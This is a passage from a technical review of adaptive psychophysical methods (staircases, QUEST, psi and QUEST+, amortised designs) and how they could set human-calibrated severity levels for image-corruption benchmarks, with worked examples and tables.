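According to Levitt's *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (1971), the only essential assumption of a staircase is that accuracy changes monotonically with stimulus strength over the range tested. The psychometric function doesn't need to follow a Weibull or any other formula, and it can drift during the session as the observer learns or tires, because the staircase will follow it.

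A staircase can fail completely if accuracy falls and then rises again as the corruption gets stronger. Chopin and colleagues point out that accuracy may then cross 75% at two strengths, and near the wrong one, errors move the stimulus further away instead of back. Added noise is unlikely to cause this problem, but rotation could, because a picture turned by 350 degrees is nearly upright.

A 50% target suits a sixteen-way naming task, where guessing is correct only 6% of the time, and some yes/no questions. In *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting*, Connolly, Zordan and McDonnell (2026) secretly shifted people's landing spots in virtual reality and asked whether they had landed where they aimed. For this question, the one-up, one-down rule finds the shift that people notice half the time.

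In a two-choice task, guessing gives 50% correct answers on average. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, found that an earlier study of the smallest change in acceleration drivers can feel had used the simple rule, which targets 50%, in such a task. Its staircases therefore moved toward differences that drivers could not reliably detect. A benchmark designer who asks viewers which of two pictures is damaged also needs a target above 50%.

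### Rules for other targets

Levitt describes a family of *transformed* rules that change how many correct answers it takes to earn a hardening step. The software raises the strength only after n correct answers in a row and lowers it after any error. If p is the probability of a correct answer at the current strength, the probability of n in a row is p^n. The staircase balances where a hardening step and an easing step are equally likely to come next:

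p^n = 0.5, so p = 0.5^(1/n)

The last column below gives the matching noise strengths for the invented observer from the worked example of constant stimuli.

| Correct answers needed for a hardening step | Target accuracy | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.346 |
| 2 | 70.7% | 0.238 |
| 3 | 79.4% | 0.191 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 0.162 |

Swapping the roles of correct answers and errors gives targets below 50%. If the task gets harder after one correct answer and easier only after two errors in a row, the target is 29.3% correct. Requiring four errors in a row lowers it to 15.9%. These targets are useless in a two-choice task because they are below chance, but with sixteen choices they are above chance and could be used for a benchmark's harshest level.

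The transformed rules cannot target 75%, or any other value between those in the table. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, solved this by making the two steps different sizes. Every correct answer earns a hardening step of size H, and every error an easing step of size E. The staircase balances where the average change is zero:

p · H = (1 − p) · E, so E/H = p/(1 − p)

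For 75% correct, the step that makes the task easier must be three times the size of the step that makes it harder. This ratio is 2 to 1 for 67%, 9 to 1 for 90% and 1 to 3 for 25%. The first equation in the 1991 paper swaps the two step sizes, although the paper states the rule correctly in words. Kaernbach (2009) confirms the misprint in *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, a message to a mailing list for hearing researchers.

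The weighted rule uses its data slightly better. Under the three-correct rule, two correct answers have no effect if an error follows them. In Kaernbach's simulations of a two-choice task, the weighted rule targeting 75% correct needed about 10% less testing time than the two-correct rule for the same precision. It was also less affected by badly chosen step sizes. Kaernbach considered the rule's simplicity more important than the small gain in time.

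Some corruption parameters, such as JPEG quality, move only in whole units, which can make unequal steps awkward. Kaernbach mentions an alternative from Tyler and Gorea (1986), who kept the steps equal but made the task harder after a correct answer only with probability 1/3. The staircase then balances where p/3 = 1 − p, which again gives 75%. The extra randomness probably makes the procedure somewhat less efficient.

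### Twenty-two trials by hand

The following example staircase has invented answers and uses the two-correct rule, so it targets 70.7% correct. It starts at an easy noise strength of 0.10 with a step size of 0.08. The step size halves after the second and fourth reversals, and the staircase stops at the sixth.

| Trials | Noise strength | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.10 | right, right | harder by 0.08 |
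| 3–4 | 0.18 | right, right | harder by 0.08 |
| 5–6 | 0.26 | right, wrong | reversal 1; easier by 0.08 |
| 7–8 | 0.18 | right, right | reversal 2; step halves; harder by 0.04 |
| 9–10 | 0.22 | right, right | harder by 0.04 |
| 11 | 0.26 | wrong | reversal 3; easier by 0.04 |
| 12–13 | 0.22 | right, wrong | easier by 0.04 |
| 14–15 | 0.18 | right, right | reversal 4; step halves; harder by 0.02 |
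| 16–17 | 0.20 | right, right | harder by 0.02 |
| 18–19 | 0.22 | right, right | harder by 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.24 | wrong | reversal 5; easier by 0.02 |
| 21–22 | 0.22 | right, right | reversal 6; stop |

The experimenter discards the first two reversals because they depend heavily on the starting point and the large first steps. The mean of the other four is (0.26 + 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.22)/4 = 0.225. In a message, Kaernbach recommends instead averaging every strength after the fourth reversal, including the one that would have come next, which gives 0.22 here.

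If the answers came from the invented observer, the true threshold would be 0.238. Such a close estimate from 22 trials would be lucky, because the standard error would have been about 0.05, or a fifth of the threshold, even if every trial had been exactly at the threshold and the experimenter had known the slope of the curve.

The first step should be large, because small steps waste trials on the way to the threshold, and in a short session the staircase may never reach it. Levitt reports that, for a staircase whose steps shrink as it goes, a first step twice the ideal size reduces efficiency by about 25%, while a first step half the ideal size eliminates nearly all of it. In Kaernbach's simulations, the best constant step size was about a sixth of the distance between the strengths for 60% and 90% correct.

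Researchers agree less on when to stop. Levitt recommends at least six or eight reversals, and Kaernbach's message suggests 12 or 16. Both recommend an even number, so that the average includes as many peaks as valleys. Connolly and colleagues averaged the last three of five reversals, which gives either peaks or valleys too much weight. However, they also ran staircases from both above and below the expected threshold, and averaging such a pair should roughly cancel the error.

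*A comparison of fixed-step-size and Bayesian staircases for sensory threshold estimation* (2007) recommends 18 to 30 reversals with the three-correct rule. With small steps, a reversal takes nearly five trials on average, so this can require as many as about 90 to 145 trials. In the study's simulations, estimates became less variable as trials accumulated, but its tests on people did not show the expected decrease. More trials may therefore help less than predicted, probably because people are less consistent than simulated observers.

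### Where fixed steps really settle

Levitt's derivation gives the stimulus strength at which steps that make the task harder balance those that make it easier, but the average strength at the reversals may differ from this value. García-Pérez (1998), in *Forced-choice staircases with fixed step sizes*, showed that this average is generally an unreliable estimate of the textbook target. Faes (2007) explains that the same staircase may converge on different accuracies for different people and stimuli, because their psychometric functions differ in spread.

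The problem is easy to reproduce for a two-choice detection task. Suppose the psychometric function is logistic with a lapse rate of 0.02, and each step covers about a fifth of the range over which accuracy rises from floor to ceiling. In a long run of the two-correct rule, the average of the reversals is a strength at which the observer is right only about 65% of the time, instead of 70.7%. This happens because an observer who sees no difference still guesses correctly twice in a row a quarter of the time. These lucky pairs carry the staircase well into the region where the observer can only guess, and shift the average toward it.

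Guessing does much less harm in a sixteen-way naming task, where the chance of two correct guesses in a row is 1 in 256. For the invented noise observer, the same calculation with fairly large steps of 0.10 gives an average of 0.243, compared with a textbook value of 0.238. So the bias matters mainly for detection thresholds.

For two-choice tasks, García-Pérez recommends combining the transformed and weighted rules, with a particular ratio of step sizes for each. If r is the ratio of the easing step to the hardening step, the balance point is where p^n = r/(1 + r). This gives the following targets:

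| Correct answers needed for a hardening step | Recommended easing step ÷ hardening step | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.51 | 77.9% |
| 2 | 1.82 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 83.2% |
| 4 | 1.19 | 85.8% |

All four targets are well above the 50% floor. The ratios do not apply to tasks with three or four answers, so they are also unsuitable for sixteen-way naming.

Another remedy is to keep shrinking the steps. Levitt describes the classic version, in which the step on trial n is a constant divided by n. Faes found that an accelerated version converged accurately whatever the spread of the curve, if the staircase began with a clearly visible stimulus and a large step. But a staircase with tiny steps can no longer track the threshold of an observer who is getting tired, so Kaernbach stops halving the step after the fourth reversal.

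### Slips, dead ends and guessable sequences

An accidental wrong response does more harm early in a staircase than late. If the observer in the hand-worked example had pressed the wrong button on trial 3, the staircase would have dropped back to 0.10 and soon recorded two reversals, halving the step size while the noise was still far from the threshold. A second accidental error soon afterwards would have cut the steps to 0.02. Climbing from 0.12 to 0.24 would then take at least 12 correct answers, and the spurious reversals would already have counted towards the stopping rule. Lilljebjörn and colleagues cite García-Pérez's finding that the starting point strongly biases staircases with fewer than 20 reversals.

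Errors can also drive a staircase to an impossible stimulus level. Kemp, Tarlao and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an auditory static distractor on the perception of an auditory moving target*, looked for the highest speed at which listeners could tell whether a sound was circling them clockwise or counterclockwise. Higher speeds make this task harder, just as more corruption makes an image task harder. One participant made so many errors at low speeds that three staircases fell below zero speed, and the researchers excluded those staircases.

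A noise staircase with fixed steps could also produce a negative noise level. If it started at a standard deviation of 0.10 and moved in steps of 0.08, two errors at the start would lower the standard deviation to −0.06. Multiplying or dividing the strength by a fixed factor prevents this, because the result never falls below zero. Alternatively, the software can show the clean photograph whenever the rule gives a negative value. But if an observer keeps returning to the clean photograph, the target accuracy may be out of reach, as 90% correct would have been for the average observer in the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues.

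A staircase with a minimum stimulus level above zero may not reach a good observer's threshold. Lilljebjörn and colleagues never made the difference in acceleration smaller than 4%. One driver answered correctly most of the time even at 4%, so the staircase stayed at the minimum instead of oscillating around a threshold. This was one reason they fitted a curve to the answers rather than averaging reversals.

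A staircase that moves in only one direction has not found a threshold, even if it flattens out. In *Dynamic Computerized Tumbling-E Testing for Temporal Reliability of Human Sequential Perceptual Decisions*, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed people a letter E in one of four orientations and shrank it over 20 trials. The average size fell from 29.4 to 5.0 minutes of arc, which they interpret as convergence, but 89.2% of the 1,077 changes between trials led to a smaller letter and only 0.6% to a larger one. Near a threshold, steps that make the task easier should roughly balance steps that make it harder, so the letters may have kept shrinking only until the trials ran out. The recorded correctness data were also unusable, so readers cannot check how often people were right at the final size.

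Observers may also work out the rule and adjust their answers, as Levitt warns. Experimenters usually address this by interleaving several staircases at random, so that the last answer no longer predicts the next stimulus. Kemp and colleagues interleaved four. Connolly and colleagues mixed forward and backward shifts with trials that had no shift, and excluded one person who did badly on the unshifted trials. A benchmark designer could interleave staircases for noise, blur and fog. Predictability matters less in a naming task than in a yes/no task, because an observer who knows that the next picture will be noisier still doesn't know whether it shows a dog or a boat.

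### One staircase, one level

A single staircase gathers its trials around one point on the curve, so Levitt interleaves two staircases to measure the curve's spread as well. Their targets lie on either side of the middle, such as 70.7% and 29.3%. In a test with five listeners, targets of 84.1% and 15.9% gave more precise estimates of the spread for the same number of trials.

For a benchmark with several severity levels, staircases may not need fewer trials than constant stimuli. In the example of constant stimuli, 560 trials gave the 50% threshold a standard error of 0.016. A perfect staircase, with every trial exactly at the threshold, would need about 280 trials to match that. But the same 560 trials also gave thresholds at 90%, 75% and 25%. Four perfect staircases would need about 850 trials to match all four standard errors, and Levitt estimates that a well-designed real staircase comes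 within about 30% of the ideal precision. Staircases still have two advantages: they don't rely on the Weibull formula, and the experimenter needs only a rough idea of where the thresholds are.

Fitting a curve to staircase data can recover other thresholds, but a short staircase contains too little information for this. Lilljebjörn and colleagues used a 2 to 1 weighted rule to target 67% correct, then estimated the smallest noticeable difference in acceleration from fitted curves. Each driver completed 20 trials with each of three simulator settings. One driver's estimate was 3.9% with one setting and 24% with another, although the study found no significant difference between the settings overall. The researchers concluded that 20 trials were "too few in hindsight".

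### A new picture on every trial

In a typical hearing experiment, a staircase can present the same tone hundreds of times and change only its loudness. An object-recognition staircase needs a new photograph on every trial, so an error may occur because the noise was too strong or because the photograph was difficult. The staircase adjusts the noise in the same way in both cases.

If the software draws each photograph at random, p in the formulas is the probability of correctly naming a randomly chosen photograph at a given corruption strength. The derivations still hold, and the staircase moves toward the threshold for the image collection as a whole, not for any single photograph.

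Averaging over easy and difficult photographs lowers precision, because it gives a shallower curve than the typical photograph has on its own, and the standard error of a threshold grows as the slope shrinks. A curve half as steep requires about four times as many trials for the same precision. A run of difficult photographs near the start can also move the staircase in the wrong direction, as early slips of the hand can.

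Each observer should see the photographs in a different random order. With a shared order, the same difficult pictures would push everyone's staircase towards milder noise at the same points, and averaging over observers would not remove the error. The software also has to add the corruption during the session, or prepare each photograph at many strengths beforehand, because nobody can predict which strength a photograph will need when it appears. ImageNet-C's five preset strengths are too coarse for this.

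## QUEST and later Bayesian procedures

A Bayesian procedure keeps a probability for every possible threshold and updates these probabilities after each answer. Its choice of the next corruption strength therefore depends on every answer so far, whereas a staircase uses only the last few. The best-known Bayesian procedure is QUEST, which Watson and Pelli introduced in 1983. Its successors work the same way but change either what the procedure estimates or how it picks the next picture.

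### QUEST on a small grid

QUEST treats the shape and slope of the psychometric function as known and only its position as uncertain. On a logarithmic axis, a higher threshold simply slides the curve to the right. The method also assumes that the threshold stays the same throughout the session and that the answers are independent of one another. King-Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, describe the procedure in detail. For image corruption it would run as follows:

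1. List candidate thresholds, evenly spaced in log strength, and give each a prior probability. Watson and Pelli used a normal distribution based on the experimenter's experience.
2. Show a picture at the most probable threshold.
3. For each candidate, multiply its current probability by the probability that an observer with that threshold would have given the answer just recorded.
4. Divide the products by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
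5. Repeat from step 2 until the session reaches a fixed number of trials or the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

Steps 3 and 4 apply Bayes' rule. The example below uses five candidate values for the noise strength at which an observer correctly names half of the objects in a sixteen-way choice. It assumes a Weibull curve with β = 2 and a lapse rate of 0.02, and the prior and the observer's answers are invented.

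| Candidate threshold | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of a correct answer at noise 0.34 | 11.0% | 27.1% | 50.0% | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| Probability after a correct answer | 2.1% | 10.6% | 29.2% | 33.9% | 24.1% |
| Chance of an error at noise 0.48 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 72.9% | 50.0% | 30.4% |
| Probability after an error | 3.5% | 16.5% | 37.4% | 29.7% | 12.9% |

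The prior peaks at 0.34, so the first picture has that much noise. The observer names it correctly. For the candidate 0.48, the product is 0.25 × 0.696 = 0.174. The five products add up to 0.513, so this candidate's new probability is 0.174/0.513, or 33.9%. That is now the highest probability, so the second picture has noise of 0.48. This time the observer is wrong. The product for 0.34 is 0.292 × 0.729 = 0.213, the sum is 0.570, and the peak returns to 0.34 with a probability of 37.4%.

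A real program uses a much finer grid. King-Smith and colleagues space their candidates 0.05 log units apart, where one log unit is a factor of ten, so neighbouring candidates differ by about 12%.

The update is valid for any strength the observer saw, even if it wasn't the recommended one. A designer can therefore round to a whole-number JPEG quality or include an easy picture without biasing the estimate. Clean photographs don't affect the estimate because every candidate threshold predicts 98% correct answers on them, so each response multiplies all the probabilities by the same number. They measure the lapse rate, which QUEST takes as given.

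Watson and Pelli proposed a stopping rule based on a chi-squared calculation. King-Smith and colleagues suggested a simpler rule: stop when the standard deviation of the current distribution falls below a chosen value. In the example, two trials reduce the standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.15 log units, so the threshold is still uncertain by about 40%.

### Testing at the mean

When the distribution is skewed, a test at its peak may rule out very little. After the two trials above, 43% of the probability lies above the peak and only 20% below it, so the average candidate (in log units) is 0.38, compared with 0.34 at the peak.

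King-Smith and colleagues test at the mean instead of the peak, in a version called ZEST (Zippy Estimation by Sequential Testing). To compare it with QUEST, they worked through every possible sequence of answers in sessions of up to 20 trials. After eight trials of a yes/no detection task, the typical error was 0.110 log units when they tested at the mean and 0.152 when they tested at the peak. In a two-choice task, 11 trials at the mean gave a more accurate estimate than 20 at the peak. Part of the gain probably comes from their prior, which was strongly skewed because it followed a histogram of 18,944 real thresholds from healthy people and patients.

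ZEST also keeps the prior in the final estimate and reports the mean. In the original QUEST, Watson and Pelli divided the prior out at the end and reported the peak of what was left, so that the experimenter's expectations would not influence the result. In the eight-trial comparison, the original QUEST had an error of 0.248 log units, more than twice that of ZEST.

The *minimum-variance method* goes a step further. For each strength it could show next, the program calculates the distribution that would follow a correct answer and the one that would follow an error. It then averages their variances, weighted by how likely each answer is:

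expected variance = P(correct) · V(correct) + P(error) · V(error)

The minimum-variance method shows the next picture at the strength that minimizes the expected variance of the threshold estimate. It needed about 18 trials to match 20 trials of ZEST in the yes/no task, but saved less than one trial in 20 in the two-choice task. Planning two trials ahead instead of one made it almost no more efficient. King-Smith and colleagues kept using ZEST in their own laboratory because it is easier to program.

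The task itself makes a larger difference. After 20 trials, the minimum-variance method left an error of 0.045 log units in the yes/no task and 0.143 in the two-choice task, where a correct answer is often just a lucky guess. One can compare tasks using a quantity with the memorable name of *sweat factor*:

K = ψ(1 − ψ) / (dψ/d log x)²

After a large number N of trials at a single strength, the variance of the log threshold is about K/N. The lowest K is 0.026 for the yes/no task and 0.060 for the two-choice task. The same formula gives 0.031 for sixteen-way naming, so by this measure one naming trial is nearly as informative as two trials of a two-choice task.

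These values assume β = 3.5, as Watson and Pelli did. K is inversely proportional to the square of β, so K is about three times as large for the invented noise observer, whose β is about 2. Even if every picture were shown at the best possible strength, estimating that observer's threshold to within 0.03 log units, or 7%, would take more than 100 trials. The 8 or 20 trials used in the vision literature are therefore probably too few for naming noisy photographs.

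### What a wrong slope does to a set of levels

For the curve in the worked example, K is lowest at the noise strength where the observer is right about 32% of the time. If all trials are run at the threshold being estimated, the 90% threshold takes more than six times as many trials as the 50% threshold for the same relative precision. Testing only heavily corrupted pictures would therefore save trials, but the milder levels would then have to be calculated from the assumed curve.

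This works only if the assumed slope is right. Suppose QUEST has found the 50% threshold exactly, at 0.346. With an assumed β of 2, the 90% level would be at 0.121 and the 25% level at 0.507. If the observer's true β is 1.5, accuracy at these strengths is 85% and 31%. Measuring the slope on a few similar pictures would cause this kind of error, because the curve for a varied collection is shallower.

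A wrong slope does much less harm when estimating a single threshold near the tested strengths. King-Smith and colleagues simulated ZEST with an assumed slope twice the true one, and 20 yes/no trials gave about the same accuracy as 17 trials with the correct slope. But the estimates were less precise than the procedure indicated. After eight trials, the calculated standard deviation was 0.116 log units, while the actual error was 0.164. A stopping rule based on the calculated uncertainty would have ended the session too early.

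### The psi method

Kontsevich and Tyler (1999) removed the need to know the slope. Their *psi method* uses a grid of whole curves, each with its own threshold and slope, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as QUEST does. To choose the next picture, it measures uncertainty by *entropy*:

H = −(sum over all candidate curves of p · log₂ p)

H is zero when one curve has all the probability, and it is largest when every curve is equally likely. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2008), in *A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics*, set out the calculation. For each strength that the next picture might have, the program

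1. averages over the candidate curves to get the overall probability of a correct answer,
2. calculates the distribution and its entropy after a correct answer, and again after an error,
3. averages the two entropies, weighted by the probabilities of the two answers.

The next picture has the strength with the lowest average. The same calculation is possible on the five-candidate grid, where the slope is fixed. After the two trials, the entropy is 2.03 bits, and a third trial would be expected to reduce it by the following amounts:

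| Noise strength of the third picture | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reduction in entropy (bits) | 0.045 | 0.079 | 0.113 | 0.122 | 0.085 |

QUEST would present a picture with noise of 0.34, but noise of 0.48 would be slightly more informative. In a sixteen-way task, guesses rarely succeed, so a correct answer to a hard picture is strong evidence for a high threshold. When the slope is also unknown, the psi method has to spread its trials across several corruption strengths, because trials at a single strength cannot show how fast accuracy falls as corruption increases.

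The calculation looks only one trial ahead, because planning the rest of the session would take far too long. A finer grid is more precise but takes longer to compute, and a curve near the grid's edge causes problems. Barthelmé and Mamassian replace the grid with a normal distribution fitted around the most probable curve, and draw random samples from it.

They also describe a variant that chooses stimuli only to reduce uncertainty about one quantity, such as the 75% threshold. This would suit a benchmark with a single calibrated level. For two thresholds, they show that the best stimulus is the one the psi method would choose, since two thresholds determine both the position and the slope of the curve. A designer who wants levels at 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% can therefore use the ordinary psi method and read all four from the estimated curve.

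### Lapses as a nuisance, and QUEST+

The psi method can also include the guess and lapse rates in its grid, but then it may use trials to estimate them. Very easy pictures are the best way to measure the lapse rate but provide little information about the threshold. *Psi-marginal* solves this by treating such quantities as *nuisance parameters*. Before calculating the entropy, it sums the probabilities of all curves that share a threshold and slope but differ in lapse rate. A trial then counts as useful only if it narrows down the threshold or the slope.

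This leaves the lapse rate uncertain instead of fixing it at a guessed value, so the interval around the threshold is correctly wider. In sixteen-way naming, only the lapse rate would need this treatment. The designer can still add clean photographs on a fixed schedule, and the procedure will estimate the ceiling from them.

Watson's QUEST+ (2017) generalises the approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, curve parameters and possible answers. With two stimulus dimensions, the software could vary both the thickness and the texture of fog. With more than two possible answers, it could distinguish calling a dog a cat from calling it a boat, if the designer has a model of how often people make each mistake.

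Each added dimension multiplies the amount of computation. Thirty corruption strengths, 30 thresholds, 15 slopes and 6 lapse rates give a table of 81,000 probabilities, which any computer can handle. A second corruption parameter with 10 settings increases the table to 810,000 probabilities, before any model parameters are added to describe the effect of that second corruption.

### Many thresholds from 240 trials

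*Bayesian adaptive estimation of threshold versus contrast external noise functions* (Lesmes, Jeon and colleagues, 2006) describes the quick threshold-versus-noise method, the closest existing parallel to setting several benchmark levels at once. Vision researchers often hide a faint striped patch in visual noise and measure how much contrast people need to see which way the stripes tilt. Repeating this at several noise levels and for several accuracy levels can take more than 2,000 trials.

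Lesmes and colleagues reduced the problem to three unknowns. In weak noise, the contrast threshold is a constant, c₀. Above a critical noise level, N_c, it rises in proportion to the noise:

threshold = c₀ for N ≤ N_c, and c₀ · N/N_c for N > N_c

The third unknown is the psychometric function's slope on a log axis, which the method assumes is the same at every noise level. Before each trial, the program searches all combinations of contrast and noise for the one with the lowest expected entropy.

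Three people took part in the test. The method used 240 trials to estimate 24 thresholds, for 65%, 79% and 92% correct at each of eight noise levels. For comparison, the same people completed 1,920 trials with constant stimuli. The two sets of thresholds agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.98. The table converts their variability from decibels to percentages.

| Typical error of a threshold | 65% correct | 79% correct | 92% correct |
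|---|---|---|---|
| Quick method, 240 trials | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| Quick method, 480 trials | 15% | 11% | 14% |
| Constant stimuli, 1,920 trials | 10% | 9% | 9% |

Simulations by Lesmes and colleagues suggest that most of these savings came from the quick method's three-parameter model rather than its adaptive choice of stimuli. The quick method needed only 25% as many trials as constant stimuli when the analysis of the constant stimuli estimated a separate threshold for each noise level, but 80% as many when that analysis used the same model. The comparison favored constant stimuli, however, because Lesmes and colleagues placed them using the observer's true thresholds, which a real experimenter wouldn't know.

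For a benchmark, a model that links conditions could save more trials than a better rule for choosing pictures. For example, if noise thresholds had a simple relationship to image size, a few parameters could describe the thresholds for small and large images together. Researchers would first have to establish that relationship. Lesmes and colleagues checked the one they used against data from constant stimuli, and recommend doing the same in any new field.

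### How the procedures perform with people

King-Smith and colleagues tested ZEST on real people, who, unlike simulated observers, can get bored and may depart from the assumed curve. They compared 967 pairs of repeated colour-threshold measurements, each from eight yes/no trials. The differences between repeats implied a standard deviation of 0.112 log units, 14% higher than the 0.098 the procedure had calculated. That gap is small for such short runs. It was wider for people with high thresholds, many of whom may have had impaired vision, with shallower or less stable curves.

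In *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye compared 64 trials of QUEST+ with constant stimuli and a simple staircase. Their 72 adult participants judged size, orientation or timing in yes/no tasks. All three methods gave similar estimates of the midpoint of the psychometric curve, where a person perceives two stimuli as equal. But QUEST+ produced curves that were too steep, so it overestimated sensitivity. Agreement was best in the easiest tasks. Paire and colleagues recommend QUEST+ for finding midpoints quickly but advise caution about its estimates of sensitivity.

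If the same bias affected a naming task, the middle level of a benchmark would be about right, but the mild (90%) level would be too noisy and the harsh (25%) level not noisy enough, as in the earlier example of a wrongly assumed slope. A designer could guard against this by measuring new observers' accuracy at the proposed levels.

An experiment in Madrid found a different weakness, a bias toward high thresholds. Four observers each completed 32 runs of a carefully tuned Bayesian procedure, with 70 trials per run, in a two-choice task of detecting a faint pattern. Separate staircase trials in the same sessions provided enough data to fit a full curve for comparison. The Bayesian estimates varied about as much as simulations had predicted, but their average was above the fitted curve's threshold for all four observers.

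The estimates also rose during the experiment, by 0.06 to 0.13 log units (15% to 35%). Growing fatigue or inattention is the most likely explanation, although it doesn't fully explain why the Bayesian procedure was affected more than the staircases. There was no such trend over 40 runs of 30 trials in a second task, where observers judged which of two patterns had more contrast. Errors from fatigue shift a detection threshold in one direction, but they tend to cancel out when the target is the point where two stimuli look equal.

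As in detection, an observer naming corrupted pictures makes more mistakes when tired, so the procedure shows cleaner pictures and the estimated threshold falls. Corruptions tested late in a session would then get milder levels than those tested early. Interleaving the corruption types, or giving each observer a different order, would at least spread the effect evenly across them.

### Misplaced priors, slips and drift

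A misplaced prior matters little if it is broad. When King-Smith and colleagues simulated ZEST with a prior centred a factor of ten too low, the procedure typically needed less than one extra trial. Their prior had a standard deviation of 0.745 log units and long tails. They found that it worked better for people with extreme thresholds than a normal distribution, whose tails shrink much faster.

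A narrow prior is more dangerous, and a grid that leaves out the true value is worse still, because no number of responses can raise a probability of zero. Lesmes and colleagues tested their method on a simulated observer whose parameters lay near the edge of the grid. After 100 trials, the threshold estimates were still biased by up to about 25%, though the results clearly showed that the observer was unusual. They suggest restarting with a wider grid if more than 15% of the probability has accumulated at the edge.

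An accidental wrong key press early on can strongly affect the first few levels the procedure chooses. Suppose the first picture in the worked example had noise of only 0.085 and the observer pressed the wrong key. The probability of the lowest candidate threshold would rise from 10% to 25%, and that of the highest would fall from 15% to 6%. With an assumed lapse rate of zero, they would change to 30% and 3%. Later answers gradually outweigh the mistake, because the procedure combines all the answers and has no step size for an error to shrink. Methods that test at the peak recover more slowly than the minimum-variance method, which makes bigger jumps after surprising answers.

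The assumed lapse rate doesn't have to be exact. Lesmes and colleagues set it at 8% and simulated observers with true rates from 1% to 14%. The estimates of c₀ and the slope were biased, but these biases largely cancelled out, and the average bias of the thresholds at the three accuracies stayed within about 6%. Underestimating the lapse rate did more harm than overestimating it, so they recommend assuming a slightly high rate.

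Late in a session, the distribution is narrow and the strength changes very little from trial to trial. If the observer's attention wanders then, a long run of unrecognisable pictures may follow, which is discouraging and gives the observer no reminder of what a recognisable picture looks like. Watson and Pelli suggested randomly varying each strength by up to 0.1 log units. King-Smith and colleagues suggested showing one much easier stimulus after a run of answers no better than chance.

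The model can also include drift. If the log threshold changes steadily, it equals T₀ + r·i on trial i, and the procedure can estimate both the starting value T₀ and the rate r. Estimating r leaves less information for estimating T₀, and fatigue may not change the log threshold linearly. But if the interval for r excludes zero, the experimenter knows that the session was too long.

### Learning to choose stimuli in advance

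The psi method and QUEST+ repeat their search for the next stimulus before every trial. *Amortised* methods do most of this work before the experiment. Developers train a neural network on many simulated sessions, and the network then selects each stimulus almost instantly.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, trained a single network both to choose the next stimulus and to estimate the parameters from the answers so far. Training rewarded the network whenever a new answer raised the probability it assigned to the simulated observer's true parameters. The user can specify which parameters matter, and the network chooses stimuli to estimate those.

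ALINE was compared with QUEST+ and psi-marginal on simulated yes/no observers with an unknown threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. All three methods estimated threshold and slope about equally well. ALINE and psi-marginal were clearly better than QUEST+ when the aim was to estimate the guess and lapse rates, because QUEST+ kept choosing stimuli informative about the threshold and slope. ALINE was also about ten times as fast as the other two. Its main limitation is that the network must be retrained for each new prior.

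*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation with IMBUE, a network that accepts a prior or earlier participants' data at the start of a session, without retraining. A filter compares this information with the current participant's answers and discards whatever doesn't fit.

The psychometric test of IMBUE used 30 yes/no trials per simulated participant. With data from five similar earlier participants, IMBUE had a lower error for threshold and slope than ALINE, QUEST+ and psi-marginal from the second trial onwards. Its lead was largest in the first few trials and shrank towards the end. With data from five unrelated participants, or with no earlier data, it did about as well as the other methods.

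In the comparison, the older methods had no information about earlier participants. They cannot use such data directly, but an experimenter can turn earlier results into a sharper prior, as King-Smith and colleagues did with their histogram. It is not known how much of IMBUE's advantage would remain against QUEST+ with such a prior. Neither network has had the kind of test on real people that ZEST and QUEST+ have had.

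Faster computation would help little when calibrating a corruption with one parameter. Lesmes and colleagues needed about a second between trials to search both contrast and noise on a Power Mac G4, and a modern computer would finish long before the observer was ready for the next picture. Amortised methods would be more attractive if a designer wanted to vary several corruption parameters together, because the tables of QUEST+ grow quickly as parameters are added. Starting from earlier participants' data could also help when many volunteers each complete only a few dozen trials, as is common online.

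Online studies can use QUEST+ through jsQuestPlus, a JavaScript version by Kuroki and Pronk (2022) that runs in the participant's browser, so choosing the next picture doesn't depend on a server connection. Producing the corrupted pictures is harder. The browser can add noise to a photograph, but more elaborate corruptions such as snow are easier to prepare beforehand. With 500 photographs at 20 strengths, that means 10,000 files for each corruption type, and the procedure chooses among the 20 strengths.

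## Choosing the threshold

The procedures described so far will find whatever threshold the designer specifies, so the designer has to choose one. The National Academies of the United States distinguish thresholds for detection, discrimination, recognition and identification. For a corrupted photograph, the threshold can be the level of corruption at which people start to see the damage, the level at which their accuracy starts to fall, or the level at which their accuracy has fallen to a fixed value such as 75%.

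### What a level at each point would test

| Where the level lies | What it tests in a model | Is the original label still fair? |
|---|---|---|
| People can just see the corruption | Whether the answer changes when the picture looks almost the same | Yes, as fair as for the clean image |
| People's accuracy begins to fall | Whether the model copes with damage that hardly affects people | Yes, for nearly all images |
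| People are 75% correct | How the model does where people have some trouble | For most images |
| People are 25% correct | Whether the model can use information that people mostly cannot | Only for a minority |

Testing at the detection threshold doesn't require labeled images. The tester can compare the model's output on the corrupted photograph with its output on the clean one and count any change as a failure.

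The threshold for noticing a corruption is a poor predictor of the threshold at which it impairs recognition, because the gap between the two depends on the corruption. Most people would notice a slight brightening beside the original image, but it would rarely stop them from recognising a dog. Corruptions set to be equally visible can therefore impair recognition by very different amounts.

### Detection thresholds in natural photographs

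*Distortions in complex images* is a data set of detection thresholds for testing HDR-VDP, a computer model that predicts whether people can see the difference between two images. It covers white noise, JPEG artefacts, the blur from enlarging a low-resolution picture, and striped patterns. Each distortion affects only a small region of a photograph, such as a patch of sky, rock or grass, or part of a face.

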